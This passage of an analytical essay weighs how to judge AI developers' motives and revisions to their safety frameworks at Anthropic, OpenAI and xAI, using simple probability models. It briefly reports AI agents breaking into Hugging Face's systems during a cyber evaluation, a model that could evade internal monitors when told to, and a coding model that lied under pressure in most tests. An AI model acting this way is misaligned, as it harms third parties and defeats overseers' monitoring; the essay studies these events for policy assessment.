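| Very strict biological safeguards | Frustrated scientists; rivals use the strictness to win customers | Less risk of a disaster involving Claude |
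| Delaying Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | Less risk of a cyberattack involving Claude |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Hard to estimate | Influence over legislation |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Defence contracts | Admiration from researchers it wants to hire |
| Supporting export controls | Hard to estimate | Chinese rivals get fewer chips |
| Refusing companies under Chinese control | Lost sales | Chinese rivals have less access to its models |
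| Detailed safety reports | Staff time; material for critics | Credibility with customers and officials |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | Good publicity shortly before a stock market listing |

Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence that it cares about more than money, because the controls hurt its competitors. The delay of Mythos is much stronger evidence. According to Constantin, Anthropic had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei says the company probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its lead. Such leads do not last. By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. A company interested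 only in money would have been very tempted to sell Mythos widely while it had no equal.

Mowshowitz agrees that the acts on the list required substantial sacrifices and does not think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act, in ways that are not obvious to the public. If so, the firm benefited more than it appeared to, and those acts are weaker evidence of its motives.

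The nine acts are not nine separate pieces of evidence. If each were twice as likely to come from a company that cares about safety as from one that doesn't, and they were independent, together they would multiply the odds that Anthropic cares by 512. But a company that only wanted a reputation for safety might do most of them as part of one plan. If all nine came from a single plan, the whole list would only double the odds. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and the acts that would not be worth doing for reputation alone should count most.

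Calvin and Amodei can also both be right, because they are partly describing different things. Most of Amodei's examples are choices that Anthropic made freely at the time, while Calvin's complaints about version 3.0 and the compliance framework concern its refusal to bind itself in advance. Mythos is encouraging evidence that Anthropic would delay a dangerous model while it has a lead, but much weaker evidence about whether it would let a rival overtake it.

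Amodei's concessions also need careful reading. He says Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, which treats them as failures of competence. Kim and colleagues found that an apology repairs this kind of failure. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the company that makes them, but the errors over the letter and the bill both favoured Anthropic. This is less suspicious than it would be in a random sample of Anthropic's mistakes, because Calvin was looking for conduct to criticise and had no reason to list mistakes that harmed only Anthropic.

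### Does censure punish candour?

Judging motives also changes how companies behave. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people. Participants judged speakers who said either "It is never okay to lie" or "It is sometimes okay to lie" and then told equivalent lies. They penalised the "sometimes" speakers more, although those speakers had been honest about their standards and the "never" speakers had broken theirs. In the five main experiments, moral ratings of the two groups differed by 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large by the usual conventions in psychology. Participants took the absolute statement as a sign of future honesty even after seeing the speaker break it, although very few of them believed that lying is never acceptable.

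This need not conflict with Jordan's finding that people forgive honest hypocrites, because Jordan's characters upheld the standard and admitted falling short of it, whereas the flexible speakers lowered the standard. A developer could similarly say, "We ought to have paused and we failed to," or "Pausing is only sometimes right." Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, says something like the second. If the experiments carry over to companies, he will lose more trust than a colleague who kept promising to pause and did not.

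Some of that loss is reasonable, since a company that decides case by case is harder to rely on than one that sticks to its commitments. The mistake is to keep trusting a company's absolute promise after the company has broken it. Executives at other developers could see this and conclude that they should promise everything without explaining anything. They might also decide to promise nothing, since the person who had kept quiet in Jordan's third study was rated best of the three. In *Michael Hallsworth*, The Tonearm's interview with the behavioural scientist about his book *The Hypocrisy Trap*, the presenter credits him with a similar warning that hunting for inconsistency creates more of it.

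The reply is that a promise is worthless if breaking it carries no penalty. Every company would then make promises, whether or not it intended to keep them, and nobody could infer a company's intentions from its promises. Even people who want companies to be candid about weakening their commitments need some penalty, because without one the commitments would be meaningless from the start.

Both sides are partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a promise brings a company 10 units of goodwill. As in the earlier model of credibility, a steadfast company expects a 30% chance of having to withdraw the promise, and a convenience-driven company expects a 90% chance. If the penalty for withdrawing is 20 units, the steadfast company expects to lose 6, so it makes the promise. The convenience-driven company expects to lose 18, so it doesn't. A penalty of this size makes promises informative,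 because only the steadfast company makes one. A penalty below about 11 deters neither company, and one above about 33 deters both.

By similar arithmetic, if outsiders notice only half of all concealed withdrawals, an assessor who wants to encourage candour should penalise a concealed withdrawal more than twice as heavily as an announced one. A company facing a penalty of 20 for announcing its withdrawal will prefer to conceal it unless the penalty for being caught is above 40.

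However, these penalties are the sum of what many critics, employees and customers decide separately, so they may easily become too large for the developer with the most attentive audience. Anthropic has such an audience because it promised more than its competitors did and because its staff answer their critics. An assessor can allow for this by asking what they would think of a company that had behaved the same way without promising anything. If they would blame that company only lightly, the extra blame is for the broken promise alone, and they should say so in their verdict. Mowshowitz showed how to reward candour and still criticise the substance when he called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had replied to Calvin directly and in detail, and then disagreed with parts of the reply.

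### Suspicion between rivals

Developers also judge each other's motives. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic does this badly. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. He believes that Anthropic began with a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he argues that people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to do so. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind.

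According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), Zarkesh cites the change to the pause commitment as an example of competitive pressure moving Anthropic's limits. He also credits the company with real investments in safety, such as bringing in outside evaluators and postponing training its next model.

Zarkesh thinks the same reasoning distorts how Anthropic sees other developers. Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports his worry that this gives the company an institutional incentive to be pessimistic about its competitors' intentions, especially OpenAI's. If OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic would have to ask whether its own racing made the world better. According to 杨, Zarkesh says that when OpenAI published data from the training of its models, people at Anthropic tended to see a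 competitive tactic rather than a sincere attempt to cooperate.

Psychologists have proposed a similar mechanism for individuals. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people are most likely to point out someone's inconsistency when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. A developer that calls a rival's restraint hypocritical avoids considering whether to show the same restraint.

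Suspicion of this kind can prevent cooperation that both sides want. Suppose two developers would each gain 4 if both slowed down, would lose 6 by slowing down alone, and would gain nothing by racing. If *t* is the probability that the other will also slow down, slowing down is worthwhile when

4*t* − 6(1 − *t*) > 0

which means *t* must be above 0.6. Each company starts at 0.5. One of them then publishes sensitive safety data, which a sincere company is twice as likely to do. A fair-minded rival would raise its estimate to 0.67 and slow down. A rival that dismisses every such act as a tactic stays at 0.5 and keeps racing, and the company that published the data learns that openness gets it nothing.

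Zarkesh's remedy is for Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to spend more time talking, and for Anthropic's staff to meet more people from outside the company. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises his view that Anthropic's example will have little effect on companies that do not trust it. His view is a serious objection to the race to the top, which depends on other companies choosing to follow.

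But the distrust may be justified. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's suspicion has historical reasons. A company that trusted a rival more after every friendly gesture would be easy to exploit. Zarkesh's own theory must also be falsifiable. If it always treats Anthropic's distrust as evidence of an incentive to distrust, nothing OpenAI did could ever make the distrust correct. He comes close to offering a test when he points to particular disclosures, because outsiders can examine them and ask whether a company with purely tactical aims would have disclosed so much.

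Companies can also reduce the amount of trust they need. Amodei's proposal, which Karpf quotes, would place evaluators inside every developer so that others could verify any commitment to slow down. In the example above, if evaluators caught cheating early enough to cut the loss from slowing down alone from 6 to 1, each company would need only a 20% probability that the other was sincere. Karpf doubts that evaluators could do this without a government behind them, and his question about their salaries remains unanswered. If evaluators could catch cheating early enough, Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down together despite their low opinions of each other's motives.

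## Three revisions judged from start to finish

Because an assessor's opinion of a company affects how they read its clauses, it helps to fix the order of work in advance and to leave the motive until late:

1. Compare the old and new clauses word for word.
2. Estimate the effect on risk, assuming that an ordinary developer under commercial pressure will apply the new text.
3. Record what the company disclosed about the change and how it explained it.
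4. List the evidence of motive, with at least one other explanation for each item.
5. Identify the remaining commitments that the same pressure would threaten.

After the third step, the assessor writes a verdict that ignores motive and assumes an ordinary developer. After the fifth, they write a second verdict about the particular company. The company's later conduct is a check on both. The results are quite different for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, OpenAI's April 2025 revision and xAI's August 2025 revision.

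### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic replaced a general promise to hold back inadequately protected models with promises to delay in two narrow situations. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one.

Under the new text, an ordinary developer would release more models without adequate safeguards, mainly when a careless rival was close. In many of those cases, the developer could already have released the model under the old escape clause, so the public loses less protection than the deleted text appeared to offer. The new Risk Reports also give outsiders some warning. Anthropic explained the main change at length but did not mention 27 smaller ones. Motive aside, the revision moderately weakens the commitment and improves public information, and its disclosure was open but incomplete.

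Competition is the best-supported motive. Anthropic cited it, and the main alternative, that the thresholds were ambiguous, would not explain why the company kept its two promises to delay. An assessor might reasonably be 80% confident that competition affected the decision. However, a company can fear its competitors because it would lose revenue or influence over how others build AI. The evidence barely distinguishes between these two fears, and 30% confidence that revenue was decisive seems defensible.

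On either version, the promises most at risk of being weakened are those that could let a rival overtake Anthropic. The verdict that uses motive therefore varies more from promise to promise. Anthropic will probably keep publishing its reports, but nobody should rely heavily on a promise if keeping it would mean Anthropic losing its position at the frontier.

Anthropic's later conduct is better than this verdict might suggest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that the company had temporarily paused some advanced training, six months after it removed its promise to do so. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The training pause and the release pause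 of 30 November show that Anthropic will sometimes stop when no rule requires it. But OpenAI had disclosed its own training pause first, so the September pause is weak evidence that Anthropic would stop while its rivals carried on.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI issued a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase existing routes to such harm, and one with "Critical" capability would open a new kind of route. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it promises them during development as well.

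The new clause on competitors applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area, but only on three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
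- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition is stricter than anything in the escape clause Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, because Anthropic never promised to stay safer than the rival that triggered the clause. But OpenAI does not say how much more protective than a rival it will be. If its usual safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still meet the condition.

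The condition about overall risk has a different weakness. Several developers could each conclude, correctly, that lowering their own safeguards would add little risk, even if together they added a great deal. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the condition is met. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends a decision, but the chief executive can decide without the group, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

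Press coverage made the revision look larger than it was. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones, but the two scales measure different things. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place and rate the remaining risk. It now rates the capability first and then decides whether the safeguards are good enough, so a well-protected model could be medium on the old scale and High on the new one. The real loosening is the clause on competitors, because the old release rule, as Fortune described it, had no such exception.

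The effect of the clause depends on how often it would apply and what difference it would make. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a rival will release a dangerous model with weak safeguards in the next two years. Suppose also that an ordinary developer would then keep its own safeguards at full strength with probability 0.7 if it had no such clause and 0.5 if it had one. The clause makes it more likely that the developer will lower its safeguards by

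0.4 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.08

or eight percentage points. These figures are guesses, but they show why a clause that sounds alarming may have a modest effect.

The rest of the revision was mixed. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research, and gave AI self-improvement its own category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written when the new version appeared, welcomed its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI rarely specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. By Zhu's count, 30 of the 42 material changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment and only 2 strengthened one.

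OpenAI disclosed the clause in a changelog entry headed "Clarify our focus on marginal risk". A reader of that entry would learn that OpenAI had an approach to careless rivals, but not that the approach allowed weaker safeguards. Motive aside, the clause is a small weakening with sensible conditions, and OpenAI described it too favourably.

There is little evidence of why OpenAI added the clause. The company gave four reasons for the revision as a whole: stronger models need more planning, frequent releases need faster tests, more companies are building advanced AI, and OpenAI had gained experience. None of these explains why a rival's carelessness should lower OpenAI's own requirements. Commercial competition is an obvious possible motive, and so is a sincere belief that extra safeguards achieve little once an unprotected model is available elsewhere. OpenAI may also have copied the idea,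 since it acknowledges in footnotes that it borrowed its reporting system from Anthropic and some of its criteria from Meta.

With so little evidence, an assessor should not let the motive change the verdict much. Competition would most threaten the instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, because a halt lets rivals catch up. It would also threaten OpenAI's voluntary practices. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) noted that some of its practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. A regulator would have less ground to object if OpenAI dropped those.

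### Did OpenAI pause because of its framework?

Sixteen months later, OpenAI faced a test of the instruction to halt. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow development of its unreleased Astra model "as required by the company's preparedness framework". OpenAI's own statements support part of this account.

Another event complicates them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. The table compares three OpenAI documents from 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks.

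| Statement | What OpenAI paused | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities under the framework |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, still on hold | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical capabilities |
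| 1 September | The same two-week pause; some larger runs for longer, including one that it restarted on 28 August | The break-in, for the two-week pause; stricter requirements for training environments, for the larger runs |

OpenAI did pause training, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But it tied only the restrictions of 7 August directly to the framework. It never wrote that the framework required the two-week pause or the delay to its largest run, and on 18 August it argued that it needed an approach that extended beyond the framework.

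Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is also debatable. It stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. This complies if those controls meet the Critical standard that the framework called for, but outsiders cannot easily check because version 2 sets out detailed standards only for High models. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still working on the rewrite eleven days after it first suspected that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update in time, but the delay meant that it was choosing its Critical safeguards while already developing a model that might need them.

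OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. A company interested only in its image would have been tempted to leave out the monitoring problems. They are also a reason to doubt one of the safeguards on which the release depended.

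Keeping one costly promise can cancel everything an observer inferred from a weakened commitment. In the earlier model, the observer saw a company weaken a commitment and lowered the probability that it was steadfast to 0.33, and the credibility of a costly promise to 0.40. If the company then keeps a costly promise, which a steadfast company is four times as likely to do as one that isn't, the odds that it is steadfast rise fourfold. The probability becomes 0.67 and the credibility 0.60, slightly more than before the weakening.

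This is too generous in OpenAI's case. After the break-in, a company that cared only about its business would also have had strong reasons to secure its systems and to be seen doing so. If a steadfast company would have paused with probability 0.9 and a convenience-driven one with probability 0.6, the odds that OpenAI is steadfast rise only by half, and credibility goes from 0.40 to 0.46. A pause over Astra alone, with no scandal to answer, would have been far more informative.

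This case is also better evidence about whether OpenAI follows its framework than about whether the framework's commitments will last. OpenAI acted on much of the framework while it was in force, which is a good sign that it would follow the rest. But it is now rewriting the framework, and nobody yet knows whether the new version will keep the instruction to halt. OpenAI also didn't invoke the clause on competitors in any of these statements. That would be stronger evidence of restraint if a rival had clearly released a comparable model without safeguards, because OpenAI could then have used the clause.

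### xAI's move from "would" to "may"

xAI (2025) published a draft Risk Management Framework on 20 February 2025, for future models that it had not begun to develop, and planned to update it within three months. The update came after six. In the version of 20 August, xAI made some parts firmer and others looser:

| Subject | February draft | August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat of serious harm | "We would immediately notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" | "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify and cooperate" |
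| A system that makes a catastrophe more likely by running | "we would temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |
| Models that seek power, spread themselves or resist correction | Example limits on four measures | No limits |
| Dishonesty under pressure | Example limit of 50% | Limit of "less than 1 out of 2" |
| Restricted questions about biology and chemistry | No limit on answers | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 |
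| Trusted users who may get answers to dangerous requests | Vetted users such as safety auditors | Large business customers under contract as well |

The change from "would" to "may" is more than tidying a draft, because "we would notify" normally becomes "we will notify" in a final version. xAI's draft was less firm than these quotations suggest, though, because it introduced the whole list as steps xAI would "potentially" take.

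The August text is better on biology and chemistry. xAI worked with outside experts to identify particular steps in making a weapon, described filters for those steps, and set a limit that a model must meet before release. The only limit left for loss of control is the one on dishonesty, which xAI measures with a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when someone presses it to lie. A model could lie in 49% of cases and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls this standard "crazy". Of the 34 material changes Zhu counts in the whole revision, 17 are weakenings, removals or relocations, 10 are strengthenings and 7 are additions, which is a more balanced split than for the other two companies.

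xAI published no explanation. Ignoring motive, the verdict is a mixed revision of a weak framework, better on one danger and worse on another, with no candour about either.

The draft contains some evidence about why xAI dropped its example limits. xAI had listed limits on how well a model could do on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. For four of them, it also listed scores by existing AI models, and every score was over the limit. On one test of biological knowledge, the example limit was 65%, and GPT-4 had scored 82%. xAI may have realised that the limits made no sense for a modern model, or it may have dropped them because Grok would have failed. Both explanations fit the scores and the deletion. Neither explains why "would" became "may". A cautious lawyer could have made that change, or an executive who wanted fewer constraints. An assessor should therefore record the motive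 as unknown.

In this case, xAI's later conduct provides evidence for judging the revision that its motive cannot. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that this was well over the limit and that xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach. The company wrote that it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". That may be true, but xAI had just made the limit a condition for release and could have exempted coding models then.

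This appears to have been a violation rather than a revision, and it lowers xAI's credibility whatever the reason for the August text. In the earlier model, a convenience-driven company is twice as likely as a steadfast one to break an easy promise, and four times as likely to break a hard one. The odds that xAI is steadfast therefore fall by half if a delay would have done it little harm, and by three-quarters if the harm would have been large. Commitments that could delay a product are the most at risk.

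xAI's later revisions have not repaired the record on candour. In December 2025 xAI brought the framework into line with California's SB 53, and in June 2026 xAI (2026) reorganised it around the EU's code of practice. Zhu found no account of either revision, although 24 of the 44 material changes in June were weakenings, removals or relocations. By then SB 53 was in force, but the Act does not define a material modification, so it is unclear whether xAI had to publish a justification.

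### The three cases side by side

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive change | A general promise to pause became two narrow promises to delay | OpenAI may require less if a rival lacks comparable safeguards | "Would" became "may"; most example limits disappeared |
| Effect on risk | Worse when a careless rival is close; more public information | Slightly worse, if OpenAI uses the clause | Better on biology and chemistry; worse on loss of control |
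| Explanation | Long, and open about the main change | Listed as a clarification | None |
| Motive | Competition, high confidence; revenue as the deciding reason, about 30% | Competition, sincere belief or imitation, low confidence in each | Unknown |
| Most exposed commitments | Delaying while in the lead | Halting work on Critical models | Any limit that would delay a product |
| Verdict ignoring motive | Moderate weakening, openly announced | Small weakening, described too favourably | Mixed revision of a weak framework, unexplained |
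| Verdict using motive | Trust the reports; discount promises that could cost it the frontier | Almost the same; watch what happens to the halt | The same |
| Where the verdicts differ | On which promises to rely on | Hardly at all | Nowhere |
| Later conduct | Paused some training and releases without a duty to | Paused training, partly because of the framework | Broke its own limit within about a week |

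Motive changes the verdict most for Anthropic, partly because its staff have written so much for assessors to analyse. Ranking the three companies by the discreditable motives found would therefore reward xAI for its silence. Assessors can avoid this by treating a missing explanation as a failure of candour in itself, and by never recording an unknown motive as a good one.

### One promise under different assumptions

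Disagreement about a motive matters only if it would change what somebody does. Take Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead. The promise became relevant in November, when the company determined that it had met the threshold for such models. Let *c* be an observer's credence that the deciding motive for version 3.0 was revenue, rather than fear of leaving the frontier to less careful rivals.

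If revenue decided the matter, a delay is unattractive even for a company in the lead, so suppose Anthropic would keep the promise with probability 0.2. If the fear of careless rivals decided it, the promise is much safer, say 0.7. The credibility of the promise is then

0.2*c* + 0.7(1 − *c*) = 0.7 − 0.5*c*

This assumes that everyone agrees Anthropic is in the lead, but Anthropic itself decides whether it is, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that its rivals are close behind. Suppose Anthropic would recognise a real lead with probability 0.3 if revenue motivates it and 0.6 otherwise. The probability that it both recognises the lead and delays is then 0.06*c* + 0.42(1 − *c*). The last column of the table shows an easier promise, to publish the next Risk Report, with probabilities of 0.90 if revenue motivates Anthropic and 0.95 otherwise.

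| Credence that revenue decided (*c*) | Delay, if the lead is undisputed | Delay, if Anthropic judges the lead | Next Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Suppose an official relies on a promise only if the company is more likely than not to keep it. She can rely on the Risk Report even if she shares the harshest critic's view of Anthropic. If the lead were undisputed, her decision about the delay would depend on whether *c* was above 0.4, and investigating the motive would be worth her time. As the policy stands, she should not rely on the delay even if she shares the warmest defender's view of Anthropic. She would do better to press Anthropic to let an outsider decide whether it has a lead, because that would help at every value of *c* in the table.

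Another official might need only a 20% chance, perhaps because the promise would supplement other protections she has. For her, the motive does matter under the present wording, because the third column crosses 0.2 at a credence of about 0.6. An assessor cannot know every reader's threshold, and so has good reason to publish the range and not just one figure.

### How to word a finding

"OpenAI gutted its safety rules to keep up with its rivals" contains a claim about the text, another about its effects and a third about the motive, and a reader cannot tell which of them the evidence supports. A finding is easier to check, and to correct, if each claim stands alone. For OpenAI's revision it might read:

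- Text: In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to require weaker safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones and three conditions hold.
- Effects: This probably increases risk slightly, and only if OpenAI uses the clause.
- Candour: OpenAI listed the clause as a clarification and did not state that it permits weaker safeguards. This is a finding about the changelog, not about anyone's intentions.
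- Credibility: There is roughly a 45% chance that OpenAI would keep a costly promise in this framework, up from 40% before it paused training in August 2026.
- Motive: Commercial competition may explain the clause, and so may a sincere view of risk or imitation of Anthropic. Confidence in each is low, meaning below 50%.
- What would change this: Evidence that someone proposed the clause to speed up a particular launch would lower the estimate of credibility. OpenAI would raise it by keeping the instruction to halt in its rewritten framework, or by declining to use the clause when a rival's conduct allowed it.

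The version and date matter because companies revise these documents often. Zhu warns that a score for an outdated version "measures a promise the developer no longer makes". Numerical confidence levels are important too, since readers disagree about what "low confidence" means.

A single word can also imply a motive that the assessor never argues for. "Quietly" suggests concealment, while "without mentioning it in the changelog" only describes what happened. "Clarified" and "streamlined" favour the company by suggesting an innocent motive, so an assessor should check the clauses before copying either word from a changelog.

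Zhu also promises to correct any entry that a developer shows to be wrong. An assessor who reports on motives needs such a policy even more, because the company may hold the only documents that could disprove the finding. The assessor should give the company a chance to produce them before publication, and should print what it sends alongside the finding.
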